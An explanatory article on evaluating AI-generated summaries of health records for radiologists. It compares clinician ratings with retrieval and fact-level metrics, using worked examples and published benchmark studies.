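# Evaluating AI Summaries with Clinicians as Raters: Expert Ratings, Retrieval Metrics and Small Test Sets

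## What a record summary for a specialist is, and two ways to score it

A record summary for a specialist is a short text that a program puts together from a patient's electronic health record, the hospital's digital file of notes, reports and test results, to help one doctor with one case. That doctor is often a radiologist, who interprets scans and may never have met the patient. There are two main ways to evaluate these summaries. Specialists can read and judge the summaries, or they can mark the important material in the record beforehand and have a program calculate how much of it the tool returned. The two methods can give different results for the same tool, and both take specialists' time, which is scarce and expensive.

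### The radiologist's situation

A radiologist typically has fewer than ten minutes to interpret a case, write the report and pass on the findings, according to McInerney, Dabiri and colleagues (2020) in *Query-Focused EHR Summarization to Aid Imaging Diagnosis*. A CT or MRI scan can contain thousands of images, and reviewing them takes most of that time. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, found a longer time at University Hospital Basel, though, using computer timestamps to calculate a mean dictation time of about 16 minutes for a head CT. Either figure leaves little time to read a patient's history, especially during on-call shifts. Lyo, Alizai and Cook (2025), in *LLM Generated Clinical Histories*, note that time pressure is heavy during those shifts.

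A patient's history can be very long. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, sampled 68 patients at Stanford Health Care and found a median of 400 notes per patient and a maximum of 9,319. The useful parts are scattered across many visits. Doctors also copy old text into new notes, so one finding may appear a dozen times, and it can be hard to tell when anyone first observed it.

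The radiologist does get the indication, a brief reason for the scan that the ordering doctor types into the request. The order form in Stanford's emergency department prompts for it with the sample entry "2 days RLQ pain, concern for appendicitis" (RLQ is the right lower quadrant of the abdomen). Larson (2025), in *Assessing Completeness of Clinical Histories Accompanying Imaging Orders*, lists five elements of a complete history: relevant past illness, what the problem is, when it began, where it is, and what the doctor suspects. The sample entry has four of them and leaves out past illness, the element that a search of the record could best supply. Larson used a language model to check 48,942 real entries from that department and found that 26.2% had all five.

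An indication with too little detail may lead staff to choose the wrong scanning protocol or leave out the contrast agent, as *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model* describes. Rajesh Bhayana, a radiologist at the University of Toronto, warns in *LLMs Improve Clinical Histories*, a page from the Radiological Society of North America, that a missing history could also lead to missed findings.

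### From query to summary

This kind of search tool starts from a query, which is the diagnosis or question it must find evidence for. For example, a radiologist who suspects a problem after looking at a scan might enter "brain tumor" or "stroke". The program splits the notes into sentences or longer passages and scores each one for relevance to the query. A simple method counts the words that the passage and the query share. A more flexible method converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the two lists are. The program then ranks the passages by score and keeps the top ones.

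After ranking, some tools copy the best sentences from the record word for word (an extractive summary), while others pass the material to a language model that writes new sentences (an abstractive summary). Some tools skip the ranking and put whole notes through a language model. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that works on one note at a time. The first prompt asks for a yes or no on whether the patient has the suspected condition or is at risk of it. If the answer is yes, a second prompt asks for the evidence.

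An extractive summary cannot contain anything that is absent from the record, and the radiologist can trace each sentence to its note. But it may read as disconnected fragments, and a sentence such as "No headache today" means little without its date. The designer also has to fix the number of sentences in advance, so a tool set to return twenty will do so even when only two are worth reading. An abstractive summary can combine facts from several notes in one readable line and be as short as the evidence warrants, but it can also state things that no note contains.

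Some tools don't need the user to enter a query. In *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*, Serapio, Chen and colleagues had language models write a fuller indication from the clinical notes. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* reports on a tool that compiles cancer histories for radiologists. In effect, the designers of these tools wrote one query in advance for all users.

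The choice of reader matters a good deal to the scoring, because a summary that suits one reader may not suit another. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten physicians on a summary tool built into the record system at UC San Diego Health. The tool used one fixed prompt for every department. One physician, who cared about the patient's colonoscopy, complained that the problem list included allergic rhinitis and bunions. Every item may have been true, and a family doctor might have wanted them. Yet of the 30 studies reviewed in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025), only 16 specified who the summary was for.

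### Two measurements on one case

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with 300 notes in her record comes to the emergency department with a headache. The radiologist enters the query "brain tumor", and an extractive tool returns five sentences.

For the first measurement, a specialist, called the annotator, reads the record before anyone runs the tool and marks every sentence that bears on a possible brain tumor. The marked sentences are the reference set. A program compares the tool's five sentences with the reference set and counts the matches. For the second measurement, another specialist, called the rater, reads the five sentences and judges whether each is relevant.

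| Sentence in the record | Annotator marked it | Tool returned it | Rater's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, surgery and chemotherapy in 2019 | yes | yes | relevant |
| Headaches for six weeks, worse on waking | yes | yes | relevant |
| New difficulty finding words | yes | yes | relevant |
| Past history of breast cancer (from a later note) | no | yes | relevant |
| Father died of a stroke | no | yes | not relevant |
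| Both optic discs swollen (eye clinic) | yes | no | never saw it |
| Unsteady on her feet since last month | yes | no | never saw it |
| Brain MRI in 2021 showed no metastases | yes | no | never saw it |

The program calculates that three of the five returned sentences are in the reference set (the tool's precision) and that the tool found three of the six sentences in that set (its recall). The rater accepts four of the five returned sentences. The difference comes from the second mention of breast cancer. Neither specialist made a mistake, since the annotator skipped the repeat after marking the fact once, and the rater judged the sentence relevant.

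A reference set takes a lot of work at the start. Someone qualified has to go through the record separately for each query, since what matters for a stroke is different from what matters for a tumor. After that, scoring takes little effort, and the evaluator can test ten versions of the tool against the same marks. However, the program counts every unmarked sentence in a summary as an error, including good ones that the annotator overlooked. Plain counting also gives all marked sentences the same weight. A radiologist would surely rather have the sentence about swollen optic discs, which can be a sign of raised pressure inside the skull, than the one about unsteadiness, but each counts as one match.

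Ratings need no marking beforehand, and they allow judgments that counting doesn't, such as grading a sentence as slightly or very useful, or accepting evidence that no annotator thought of. But clinicians have to rate again for each new tool or version, because there is new output to read. The radiologists who worked with Ahsan and colleagues spent about nine hours assessing output for an evaluation set of 16 pairs of patient and diagnosis. The rater in the invented case also has no way of knowing about the eye clinic, so a tool that missed half of what the annotator marked still gets a good-looking score of four out of five. Ratings may be lenient too. McInerney and colleagues, who used both measurements on one tool, expected confirmation bias to push the ratings up.

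Abstractive summaries are harder to score. Suppose a second tool writes: "Treated breast cancer, six weeks of morning headaches and a recent seizure." The sentence isn't copied from the record, so the evaluator has to compare facts instead of matching words. Cahoon and colleagues define fact recall as the share of the reference facts that appear in the response, and fact precision as the share of the response's facts that the reference supports. If the six marked sentences serve as six reference facts, the second tool's fact recall is two out of six and its fact precision is two out of three.

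The third statement, the seizure, is in none of the 300 notes. Fact precision alone would not reveal this, because the score would have been the same if the tool had instead mentioned the woman's high blood pressure, which is in her record but not in the reference set. Raters can separate the two cases if the form requires it. Ahsan and colleagues asked their radiologists first whether the evidence was present in the note, and only then whether it was relevant. The first question takes more work. Their software highlighted the sentences most similar to the tool's statement, but where those did not fit, the radiologist had to read the whole note.

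Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Of these, 16 combined automatic metrics with human evaluation, 10 used only automatic metrics and 4 used only human evaluation.

### Text-overlap metrics

Many of the automatic scores in this literature measure how similar a summary is to a reference text, which is normally a summary written by a physician. These scores do not count marked sentences.

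ROUGE, which dates from 2004, is the usual word-overlap score for summaries. Its basic form gives the share of the reference text's words, or two-word sequences, that also occur in the tool's summary. A variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, instead measures the share of the output's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that occur in the reference text. Because a very short output could score well this way, the formula includes a penalty for brevity.

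BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) doesn't require identical words. It uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, then pairs every word with the closest one in the other text and averages the similarities. Zhang and colleagues designed it because BLEU handles paraphrase poorly. For example, given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

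In medicine, counting shared words can not only underrate a paraphrase but also score a dangerous error far above a correct statement. If the reference text is the sentence about the woman's MRI, "Brain MRI in 2021 showed no metastases", a summary with "Brain MRI in 2021 showed metastases" contains six of its seven words, while "Brain scan clear in 2021" contains three. BERTScore would probably give the paraphrase more credit, but the missing "no" should still lower the score only slightly, because all the other words have close matches.

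All three metrics need a reference text, which is hard to get for record search. Hospitals already have a physician's account of each admission, so *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* could compare its model's output with physicians' summaries. But nobody routinely writes a summary of one patient's record for one suspected diagnosis. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, a study of clinical summaries set in the radiology workflow, had no ideal summaries and used the source text as the reference instead. This lowers the scores based on word sequences regardless of the summary's quality, because a summary is always much shorter than its source.

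### Hallucination and omission

The two basic errors in a summary are hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination is a statement that the source does not support, like the invented seizure. An omission is something the reader needed that is in the source but not in the summary, like the missing optic discs.

Real cases are often less dramatic than the invented one. In the comments that Kahl and colleagues collected, a cardiologist's note described the narrowing of a heart valve as "severe", but the summary described it as "moderate". Another summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, though one of the notes it covered mentioned this. Some omissions happen before the model writes anything. The same tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output together, so whole documents were left out when a patient's notes were long.

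Evaluators have to decide what counts as a hallucination. When a summary says "moderate" instead of "severe", Kahl and colleagues put the error in a category of hallucinated or erroneous information, whereas *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* keeps inaccuracy as a separate class. Inferences are harder to classify. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a model named hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, for a patient whose doctor had mentioned only cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The raters called that a hallucination. The definition in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* exempts whatever the text entails, and two physicians could reasonably disagree about whether those two facts entail the diagnosis.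 Unless evaluators settle such cases in advance, their hallucination rates will depend on who did the rating.

The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them, and Kahl and colleagues consider missing information the harder one to detect. A careful reader can look up a doubtful statement, but noticing an omission requires knowing the record, which in practice means having read it.

### The questions, in the order of the work

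1. Who will read the summary, and with what query in mind?
2. What should annotators mark, sentences or facts, and how will the program count repeats and near-matches?
3. What will the raters have in front of them (the output alone, or the notes as well), and what exactly will the form ask?
4. How often do two specialists give the same judgment on the same item? This has to come before any verdict on a metric, because a score that departs from one radiologist about as often as a second radiologist does is not obviously at fault.
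5. Do the automatic metrics rank single summaries as the specialists do, or only whole tools by their averages?
6. How much can a few dozen cases support, when many of the judgments come from the same patient or the same rater?
7. Can a language model that scores the output, a model judge, take over some of the specialists' work, and who checks it?
8. Does a radiologist who has the summary read the scan better, or faster, than one who does not?

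## Marking relevant sentences and computing retrieval metrics

A retrieval metric compares what a tool returned with what annotators marked as relevant, so the score depends on both the tool and the marking. Before scoring, the evaluator has to choose the patients and queries, how much of each record the annotators will read, and how finely they will grade relevance.

### Choosing the patients and the queries

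Evaluators should sample patients at random from the group the tool will serve. Cahoon and colleagues drew theirs from adults with at least 100 notes before their latest hospital admission, and filtered out surgical and pre-procedure admission notes so that such visits would not fill the sample. Rules like these limit which patients the scores apply to, and the tool could do better or worse on someone with five notes.

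It is best to finalize the queries before anyone reads the evidence. An annotator who has just read "Both optic discs swollen" is likely to think of a query that this sentence answers, and may reuse its words. Such a query makes the search easier than one written by a radiologist who has never seen the note.

One way to avoid this is to take the queries from a source other than the notes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CliniQ*, used the diagnosis, procedure and drug codes for each hospital stay in MIMIC-III, a public database of deidentified records. They shortened the official wording to something a user might type, so a long entry for one type of tuberculosis became "Pulmonary tuberculosis". This gave them 1,246 queries for 1,000 discharge summaries. Cahoon and colleagues had a language model write questions from the doctor's admission note, but accepted only earlier notes as evidence.

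ArchEHR-QA, a public dataset and competition from the US National Library of Medicine, tests systems on answering real patients' questions about a hospital stay. This is quite different from a radiologist's search, but experts have labeled every sentence of the dataset's notes. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) describe how they built it in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course of Hospitalization*. They took posts from a public health forum and used a word-matching search to find discharge summaries that fitted each one. They read the top ten and kept only notes that could help to answer the post. Where necessary, they changed small details, such as "mother" to "father".

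The ArchEHR-QA and CliniQ methods both favor queries that have an answer, because diagnosis codes name diseases the patient had and Soni and Demner-Fushman discarded notes without evidence. But radiologists also search for diseases that turn out to be absent, and the right output may then be a very short list or nothing. An evaluation of a record-search tool should include some of these queries. Recall is undefined when no sentences are marked relevant, so the simplest approach is to report separately how many sentences the tool returned for these queries.

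### Marking whole records or pooled outputs

An annotator who reads the entire record for each query produces the most complete reference set. Patients in the Stanford sample had a median of 400 notes, so few evaluators can do this for more than a handful of patients.

Soni and Demner-Fushman reduced the work by cutting every paragraph with no relevant sentences from the notes, except for useful context such as section headings. The remaining excerpts average 25.7 sentences, and almost half of those sentences have some relevance. A tool tested on these excerpts never has to pick a few useful sentences out of thousands, which is the hard part of searching a real record.

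Pooling keeps the whole record, but annotators read only the sentences that at least one tool has found. The evaluator runs several different tools on the same query, takes the top 20 sentences from each, removes duplicates, shuffles the rest and hides which tool each came from. Three tools would give at most 60 sentences to judge. The method is well established at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference run by the US standards institute NIST. TREC's *QA Judgments* describes question-answering evaluations in which a single assessor for each question judged the unique responses pooled from all the submitted runs. Even with pooling, expert judging is limited in scale. According to Zhao and colleagues, TREC's medical records evaluations of 2011 and 2012 produced only 85 queries in total, with 5,895 relevant items. CliniQ has 77,206 judgments because a language model made them and experts checked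 a subset.

Annotators need a rule for copied text before they start marking. If the annotator marks one copy of a finding and the tool returns another, a program that matches sentence numbers counts an error. The ArchEHR-QA organizers' 2026 call for participation asked for the "minimal set" of supporting sentences. That works for one short excerpt, but in a record full of copies the choice among them would be arbitrary. A better rule for whole records is to group all the sentences that state the same fact and give the tool credit once if it returns any of them. Cahoon and colleagues automated much of this work by searching the record for every other mention of each supporting fact.

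### Graded labels in ArchEHR-QA

ArchEHR-QA labels sentences as essential, supplementary or not relevant. The answer must use the essential sentences. Supplementary sentences add support, but the answer can do without them, and all others are not relevant. In one case, a relative asks why surgeons performed an emergency repair on the patient's aorta, the body's main artery. The sentences about the rupture and the operation are essential. A sentence that refers to the operative note and mentions two cardiac arrests is supplementary, and the later sentences about wound healing are not relevant.

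Essential sentences were hard to distinguish from supplementary ones. After the first round of labeling, a licensed clinician reviewed 3,450 labels and kept 77.1% of them. Demner-Fushman then reviewed the clinician's version and kept 84.7%. In both reviews, the most common change was from essential to supplementary. These percentages probably overstate how reliable the labels are, because each reviewer edited existing labels instead of labeling the sentences from scratch.

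The grades allow strict scoring, which counts only essential sentences as relevant, and lenient scoring, which also makes some allowance for supplementary ones. The strict score decided the evidence ranking in both years. Evaluators should spell out the rule they used, because "strict" and "lenient" have other meanings elsewhere. At TREC, for instance, "lenient" meant accepting an answer even if its document did not support it.

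Teams had to choose their prompts and cutoffs mainly on 20 development cases, because the organizers withheld the test labels and scored at most three submissions per team. Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, report that these cases contained 428 sentences, compared with 2,599 in the 100 test cases from 2025 and 1,596 in the 47 new test cases from 2026. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, report a strict recall of 81.8% for their best development run but 67.0% for the version they submitted, which combined seven runs by majority vote. They suggest that the test cases differed from the development cases, and the 2026 test notes were longer, averaging 34 sentences versus 21. Picking the best of many runs on 20 cases would also make the development figure too high.

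### Precision, recall and F1 at a cutoff

Suppose the 58-year-old woman with the headache had only ten sentences in her record, and a tool ranked all ten for the query "brain tumor". An annotator has graded each sentence with the ArchEHR-QA labels.

| Rank | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headaches for six weeks, worse on waking | essential |
| 2 | Father died of a stroke | not relevant |
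| 3 | Unsteady on her feet since last month | supplementary |
| 4 | Breast cancer, surgery and chemotherapy in 2019 | essential |
| 5 | Takes ibuprofen for knee pain | not relevant |
| 6 | Allergic to penicillin | not relevant |
| 7 | Both optic discs swollen | essential |
| 8 | Flu vaccine given in October | not relevant |
| 9 | Brain MRI in 2021 showed no metastases | supplementary |
| 10 | Next appointment in two weeks | not relevant |

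The radiologist sees only the top k sentences, where k is the cutoff. The basic scores are:

Precision@k = relevant sentences in the top k / k

Recall@k = relevant sentences in the top k / all relevant sentences

F1@k = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. The tool found two of the three essential sentences at a cutoff of five under strict scoring.

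| Scoring rule at k = 5 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (essential only) | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Lenient, supplementary counts as relevant | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lenient, supplementary left out of the count | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.57 |

There are two lenient rows because ArchEHR-QA seems to have used both rules. The organizers wrote on the 2025 ArchEHR-QA site that essential and supplementary labels would both count as answers. That rule gives a tool more sentences to find, so the lenient score can be lower than the strict one. When Soni and Demner-Fushman tested Meta's language model Llama 4, switching from strict to lenient scoring raised precision from 56.9% to 79.1% but lowered recall from 47.6% to 35.9% and F1 from 51.8% to 49.4%. In the 2026 results of Arvan and colleagues, strict and lenient recall are identical to two decimal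 places on both the development and test cases, while lenient precision is higher. These results fit a rule under which returning a supplementary sentence neither raises nor lowers a tool's score.

A cutoff also puts a ceiling on the scores. With three essential sentences, strict precision at five cannot exceed 0.60, even for a perfect tool. Chouhan and Gertz (2025), in *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tried several cutoffs on the 20 development cases, ranking sentences by how close their meaning was to the question. Their strict scores were:

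| Cutoff k | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 54 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The longest excerpt has 54 sentences, so the last row shows the scores for returning every sentence. Its F1 is within 0.01 of the best in the table. On these short excerpts, F1 hardly distinguishes returning ten sentences from returning all of them, so evaluators should calculate the score for returning everything before interpreting a tool's result. Yurt and colleagues included this baseline in their plots. They also found that the official script for a related subtask, matching answer sentences to evidence, did not give 100% recall even when a program marked everything as relevant. They attribute this to how the organizers defined the calculation. Running empty and complete outputs through a scoring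 script takes a few minutes and can reveal rules that the written description leaves out.

The cutoff k should match the number of sentences the reader will read. If a radiologist will read ten sentences between scans, precision and recall at ten are the relevant figures, even if another cutoff gives a better F1.

### Scores for the whole ranking

Precision and recall at five would stay the same if the tool had put the headaches fifth instead of first. Average precision (AP) takes the order into account. The program stops at each relevant sentence in the ranking, calculates precision at that rank, and divides the sum by the number of relevant sentences:

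AP = (sum of precision@i over every rank i that holds a relevant sentence) / all relevant sentences

Under strict scoring, the relevant sentences are at ranks 1, 4 and 7, so AP = (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/7) / 3 = 0.64. A relevant sentence that the tool never returns adds zero to the sum. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all queries.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) uses the grades as well as the order. The evaluator gives each label a gain g, here 2 for essential, 1 for supplementary and 0 for not relevant, and the program divides each gain by a discount that grows with the rank i:

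DCG@k = sum of gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to k

NDCG@k = DCG@k / DCG@k of the best possible order

For the ten sentences, DCG@10 = 2/1 + 1/2 + 2/2.32 + 2/3 + 1/3.32 = 4.33. The best order would put the three essential sentences first and the two supplementary ones next, for a DCG of 5.08, so NDCG@10 = 4.33/5.08 = 0.85. If the sentences about the optic discs and the unsteadiness swapped places, NDCG would rise to 0.89, while average precision with both grades counted as relevant would stay at 0.71. Some programs use 2^g − 1 as the gain instead of the grade g itself, which makes an essential sentence worth three times as much as a supplementary one rather than twice as much.

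AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from the evaluation of diagnostic tests. The curve plots the share of relevant sentences above a threshold against the share of irrelevant sentences above it, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen relevant sentence ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one:

AUROC = pairs in which the relevant sentence ranks higher / all pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant sentence

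Strict scoring gives 3 relevant and 7 irrelevant sentences, which makes 21 pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant sentence. The sentence about headaches ranks above all 7 irrelevant sentences, the one about breast cancer above 5, and the one about optic discs above 3. The relevant sentence therefore ranks higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, so AUROC is 15/21 = 0.71. Random ordering would average 0.50.

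### When only 2% of the sentences are relevant

A tool can have an excellent AUROC and still be of little use to a radiologist. If 20 of a record's 1,000 sentences (2%) are relevant, an AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, 49 of the 980 irrelevant sentences (5%) rank above each relevant one.

Two different rankings have this AUROC. Tool A puts 49 irrelevant sentences at the top, followed by all 20 relevant ones. Tool B puts 10 relevant sentences at the top, then 98 irrelevant ones, then the other 10 relevant ones. A radiologist who reads the top 20 sentences finds no relevant ones with tool A and 10 with tool B. Tool A's precision is at most 20/69, or 0.29, at any cutoff, and its average precision is 0.17.

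AUROC is so high because most of the pairs it is computed from include an irrelevant sentence far down the list, which nobody will read. Precision depends on the few sentences at the top and, unlike AUROC, on how common relevant sentences are. A random ranking has an expected precision of 0.02 in this record, but about 0.26 on the ArchEHR-QA excerpts under strict scoring. Precisions from different datasets therefore can't be compared without the share of relevant sentences in each.

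### Micro and macro averages

There are two ways to combine retrieval scores across cases. A macro average is the mean of the individual cases' scores, so every case has the same weight. A micro average adds up the numbers of correct, returned and relevant sentences across all cases and calculates one score from the totals, which gives more weight to cases with more sentences.

If a tool returns the only two relevant sentences in one case, its F1 for that case is 1.00. If it returns ten sentences in a second case, five of them among the 20 relevant ones, its F1 there is 0.33. The macro F1 is the mean of the two scores, 0.67. The micro F1 uses the totals of 7 relevant sentences returned, 12 sentences returned and 22 relevant sentences, which give 2 × 7 / (12 + 22) = 0.41.

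ArchEHR-QA ranks teams by micro F1. Macro F1 was higher in nine of the ten strict results that Soni and Demner-Fushman reported. This probably means that the models did worse on cases with many essential sentences, since the 75-word limit on answers leaves little room to cite them all. Soni and Demner-Fushman took it as a sign of consistent performance across cases.

Cases where a system selects no sentences can also lower macro precision, because a program normally gives them a precision of zero, but they don't affect micro precision. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, got a micro precision of 72.9% but a macro precision of 55.2% when they kept only sentences chosen by a majority of model runs, possibly because no sentence won a majority in some cases. When they instead kept every sentence chosen by at least one run, micro recall rose from 42.2% to 63.6%, micro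 precision fell to 64.7%, and micro F1 rose from 53.4% to 64.2%.

Another option is to average precision and recall first and calculate F1 from the averages. At k = 10, Chouhan and Gertz report a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.71, which would give an F1 of 0.54. They report 0.50, presumably because they calculated F1 for each case and then averaged. For a tool that serves one patient at a time, the macro average is usually closer to what its users will experience, but reporting both is easy.

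### Relevant sentences that nobody marked

Annotators miss some relevant sentences, and pooling misses any that none of the pooled tools returned. Because the program counts any unmarked sentence a tool returns as an error, these gaps can make the scores too high or too low.

If no tool in the pool had returned the sentence about the optic discs, the annotator would never have seen it, and the reference set would have only two essential sentences. The tool in the example ranked that sentence seventh, so leaving it out of the reference set would raise the tool's recall at five from 0.67 to 1.00 and its average precision from 0.64 to 0.75. A better tool might rank the optic disc sentence second and keep the others in the same order. Its average precision would be 0.87 with complete marks but 0.70 with the incomplete ones, which is lower than the worse tool's 0.75.

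This affects new tools most, since the pool contains only what older tools could find. The evaluator can have an annotator judge the unmarked sentences in the new tool's top k, add the relevant ones to the reference set and score all the tools again. If there isn't time, the evaluator should at least report how many of the top k nobody has judged. The data file must therefore distinguish "judged not relevant" from "never judged".

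### Fact recall and fact precision

For abstractive summaries, the unit is a fact. Someone, usually a language model, splits the reference answer and the tool's response into short statements that cannot be divided further, such as "Patient was diagnosed with Type 2 Diabetes (2021-09-13)" from Cahoon and colleagues. A human or model judge then checks each statement against the other text. A text supports a fact if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the fact. Fact recall is the share of reference facts that the response supports, and fact precision is the share of response facts that the reference supports.

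Fact precision depends on how the evaluator splits a summary into facts. In the summary "Treated breast cancer, six weeks of morning headaches and a recent seizure", only the seizure lacks support. If each item is one fact, precision is two out of three. A finer split gives six facts: she had breast cancer, she had treatment for it, she has headaches, they began six weeks ago, they come in the morning, and she had a recent seizure. Precision is then five out of six. An evaluator who compares two tools must split both outputs, and the reference, by the same rule.

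Both scores weight all facts equally, which Cahoon and colleagues name as a limitation. Graded labels could help. If annotators mark some reference facts as essential, the program can calculate recall for those alone.

Cahoon and colleagues used both scores on BRIE, their benchmark of 508 questions about the records of Stanford patients. A reference answer in BRIE has a median of five supporting facts. They tested nine language models with up to five ways of supplying the record, and fact recall ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. Fact precision was lower, from 0.17 to 0.63. An automated check of responses to 50 questions found support somewhere in the patient's record for 99.2% of the facts, so the low precision came mostly from true statements missing from the reference answer. Some of these were surely padding, but others may have been as useful as the facts in the reference answer.

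### Questions with several valid answers

A question such as "What is her cancer history?" can reasonably mean the diagnosis and first treatment, the whole course of the disease, or the latest follow-up, so two specialists could write different reference answers that are both right.

To measure how much this matters, Cahoon and colleagues sampled 100 BRIE questions. They had a language model write narrower versions of each question, varying the period covered, the topic or the level of detail, and answer each version from the record. Four board-certified physicians then judged whether each answer also correctly answered the original question. They judged at least one answer correct for 87 of the 100 questions, and the average question had 3.18 valid interpretations.

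They then rescored the same model responses against whichever reference answer gave the highest score. Fact recall rose by 0.12 (a relative gain of 31%) and fact precision by 0.14 (45%). Part of the gain is built into the method, because extra references can never lower a response's score. A narrow reference is also easier to cover in full. Cahoon and colleagues therefore call this the most optimistic scenario, and even then the models left out relevant facts.

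Anyone who copies the method should calculate recall and precision from the same reference answer. Otherwise, a response's recall could be based on a narrow reading of the question and its precision on a broad one.

The order of the systems changed less than their scores did. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at the top and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at the bottom, but some systems in between changed places. Kimi K2.6, when given the most recent 180,000 tokens of the record, rose from tenth to fourth in fact recall. A hospital choosing among the middle-ranked systems might therefore buy a different one depending on whether the evaluator wrote one reference answer per question or several.

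## A study that used both measures: radiologists and a record-search tool

McInerney and colleagues evaluated a record-search tool with both measures. Radiologists marked the relevant sentences in advance for some patients and judged the tool's output for others. The tool is now outdated, and by 2023 several of the same researchers had moved on to the language models that Ahsan and colleagues tested. In a more recent study by Serapio and colleagues, 20 radiologists rated histories written by language models as more comprehensive and more factual than those from the doctors who ordered the scans. The 2020 evaluation is still worth studying because the tool's advantage over simple word matching looks quite different on the two measures.

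### Training on later diagnoses

Radiologists could mark the relevant sentences in thousands of records to train a neural network to find them, but the marking would cost far too much. The team instead used diagnosis codes, which hospitals already store. The records came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and covered patients with at least one brain MRI and one emergency visit between 2004 and 2019. Of these patients, 19,841 had usable notes.

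If a code appeared at least twice in a patient's record, the team treated it as an ongoing condition and looked for a relevant radiology report from the year before the code first appeared. The network received the notes from before the date of that report and predicted which diagnoses would appear after it. One patient at one such date is called an "instance".

To make the prediction, the network converts each sentence and the queried diagnosis into lists of numbers (vectors) and gives every sentence a weight:

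weight of sentence i = exp(sᵢ · q) / sum of exp(sⱼ · q) over all sentences j

Here sᵢ is the vector of sentence i and q is the vector of the query. The product sᵢ · q is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the weights add up to 1. The network takes the weighted average of the sentence vectors and uses it with q to predict whether the patient will get the diagnosis. Training adjusts the network to improve these predictions, which should raise the weights of sentences with early evidence. For example, if a patient had new headaches and blurry vision and was later diagnosed with a brain tumor, the sentences reporting those complaints should get high weights for the query "brain tumor". After training, the tool no longer needs the prediction and simply shows the sentences with the highest weights, in order.

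Most diagnoses are rare, so a network could do well without using the notes, either by always predicting "no" or by guessing from how common a diagnosis is. The team therefore reweighted the training examples and resampled the diagnoses that patients did not get to match the mix of common and rare conditions among those they did get.

A radiologist arranged the codes into a tree of 3,310 categories, from broad ones such as "Infection" down to single codes. The team trained three versions of the network, which differ in how they represent the query. The Indicator version uses only a label for the category, the Description version uses the category's written description, and the Hierarchy version also uses the descriptions of the categories above that one in the tree.

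For comparison, the team used two methods that need no training on the codes. One matches words against the query's description and gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF similarity). The other compares vectors from ClinicalBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on clinical notes.

### Marking sentences, then rating output

| | Marking in advance | Rating the output |
|---|---|---|
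| Instances | 37 | 12 |
| Patients | 35 | 7 |
| Queries | 162 | 23 |
| Sentences | 1,840 marked as relevant | 900 judged, relevant or not |

Two radiologists did the marking. They first read the patient's later reports, up to a year after the date that split the record, and tagged the diagnoses that mattered. They went back to the earlier notes and tagged each sentence relevant to one of those diagnoses. On the annotation screen, they were asked to cover the last 1,000 sentences before an MRI. The team gave no guidance on how many sentences to mark, because it wanted to know what radiologists find important. On the four instances that both radiologists marked, one tagged far more sentences than the other.

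For the rating, the team sampled new instances. A radiologist again chose the queries from the later reports, then judged whether each of a tool's top 20 sentences was relevant to the query. To save time, the team compared only the best trained method, the Hierarchy version, and the best untrained one, word matching. Validated precision is the share of judged sentences, pooled across all queries, that were marked relevant. The appendix mentions only one annotator for this round, so the ratings probably reflect one person's judgment.

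Several parts of this design are worth copying. The radiologists did not know which tool had produced which sentences, so a preference for the new tool could not affect their ratings. The team used the experts' marks and ratings only to evaluate the tools, not to train them. It also collected the ratings on new cases. The two tools being rated had scored best on the marked cases, so reusing those cases could have carried any luck in the scores into the ratings.

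Choosing queries from later reports is also a good idea, because the evaluation then covers diagnoses that turned out to matter for the patient. The codes would have been a poor substitute, since they included only 107 of the 212 diagnoses that the radiologists tagged over both rounds. They also included 231 diagnoses that the radiologists had not tagged, though some of those may have been correct but unimportant. A follow-up study, *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024), dropped the codes as noisy and too vague about time, and used a language model to extract diagnoses from the notes instead.

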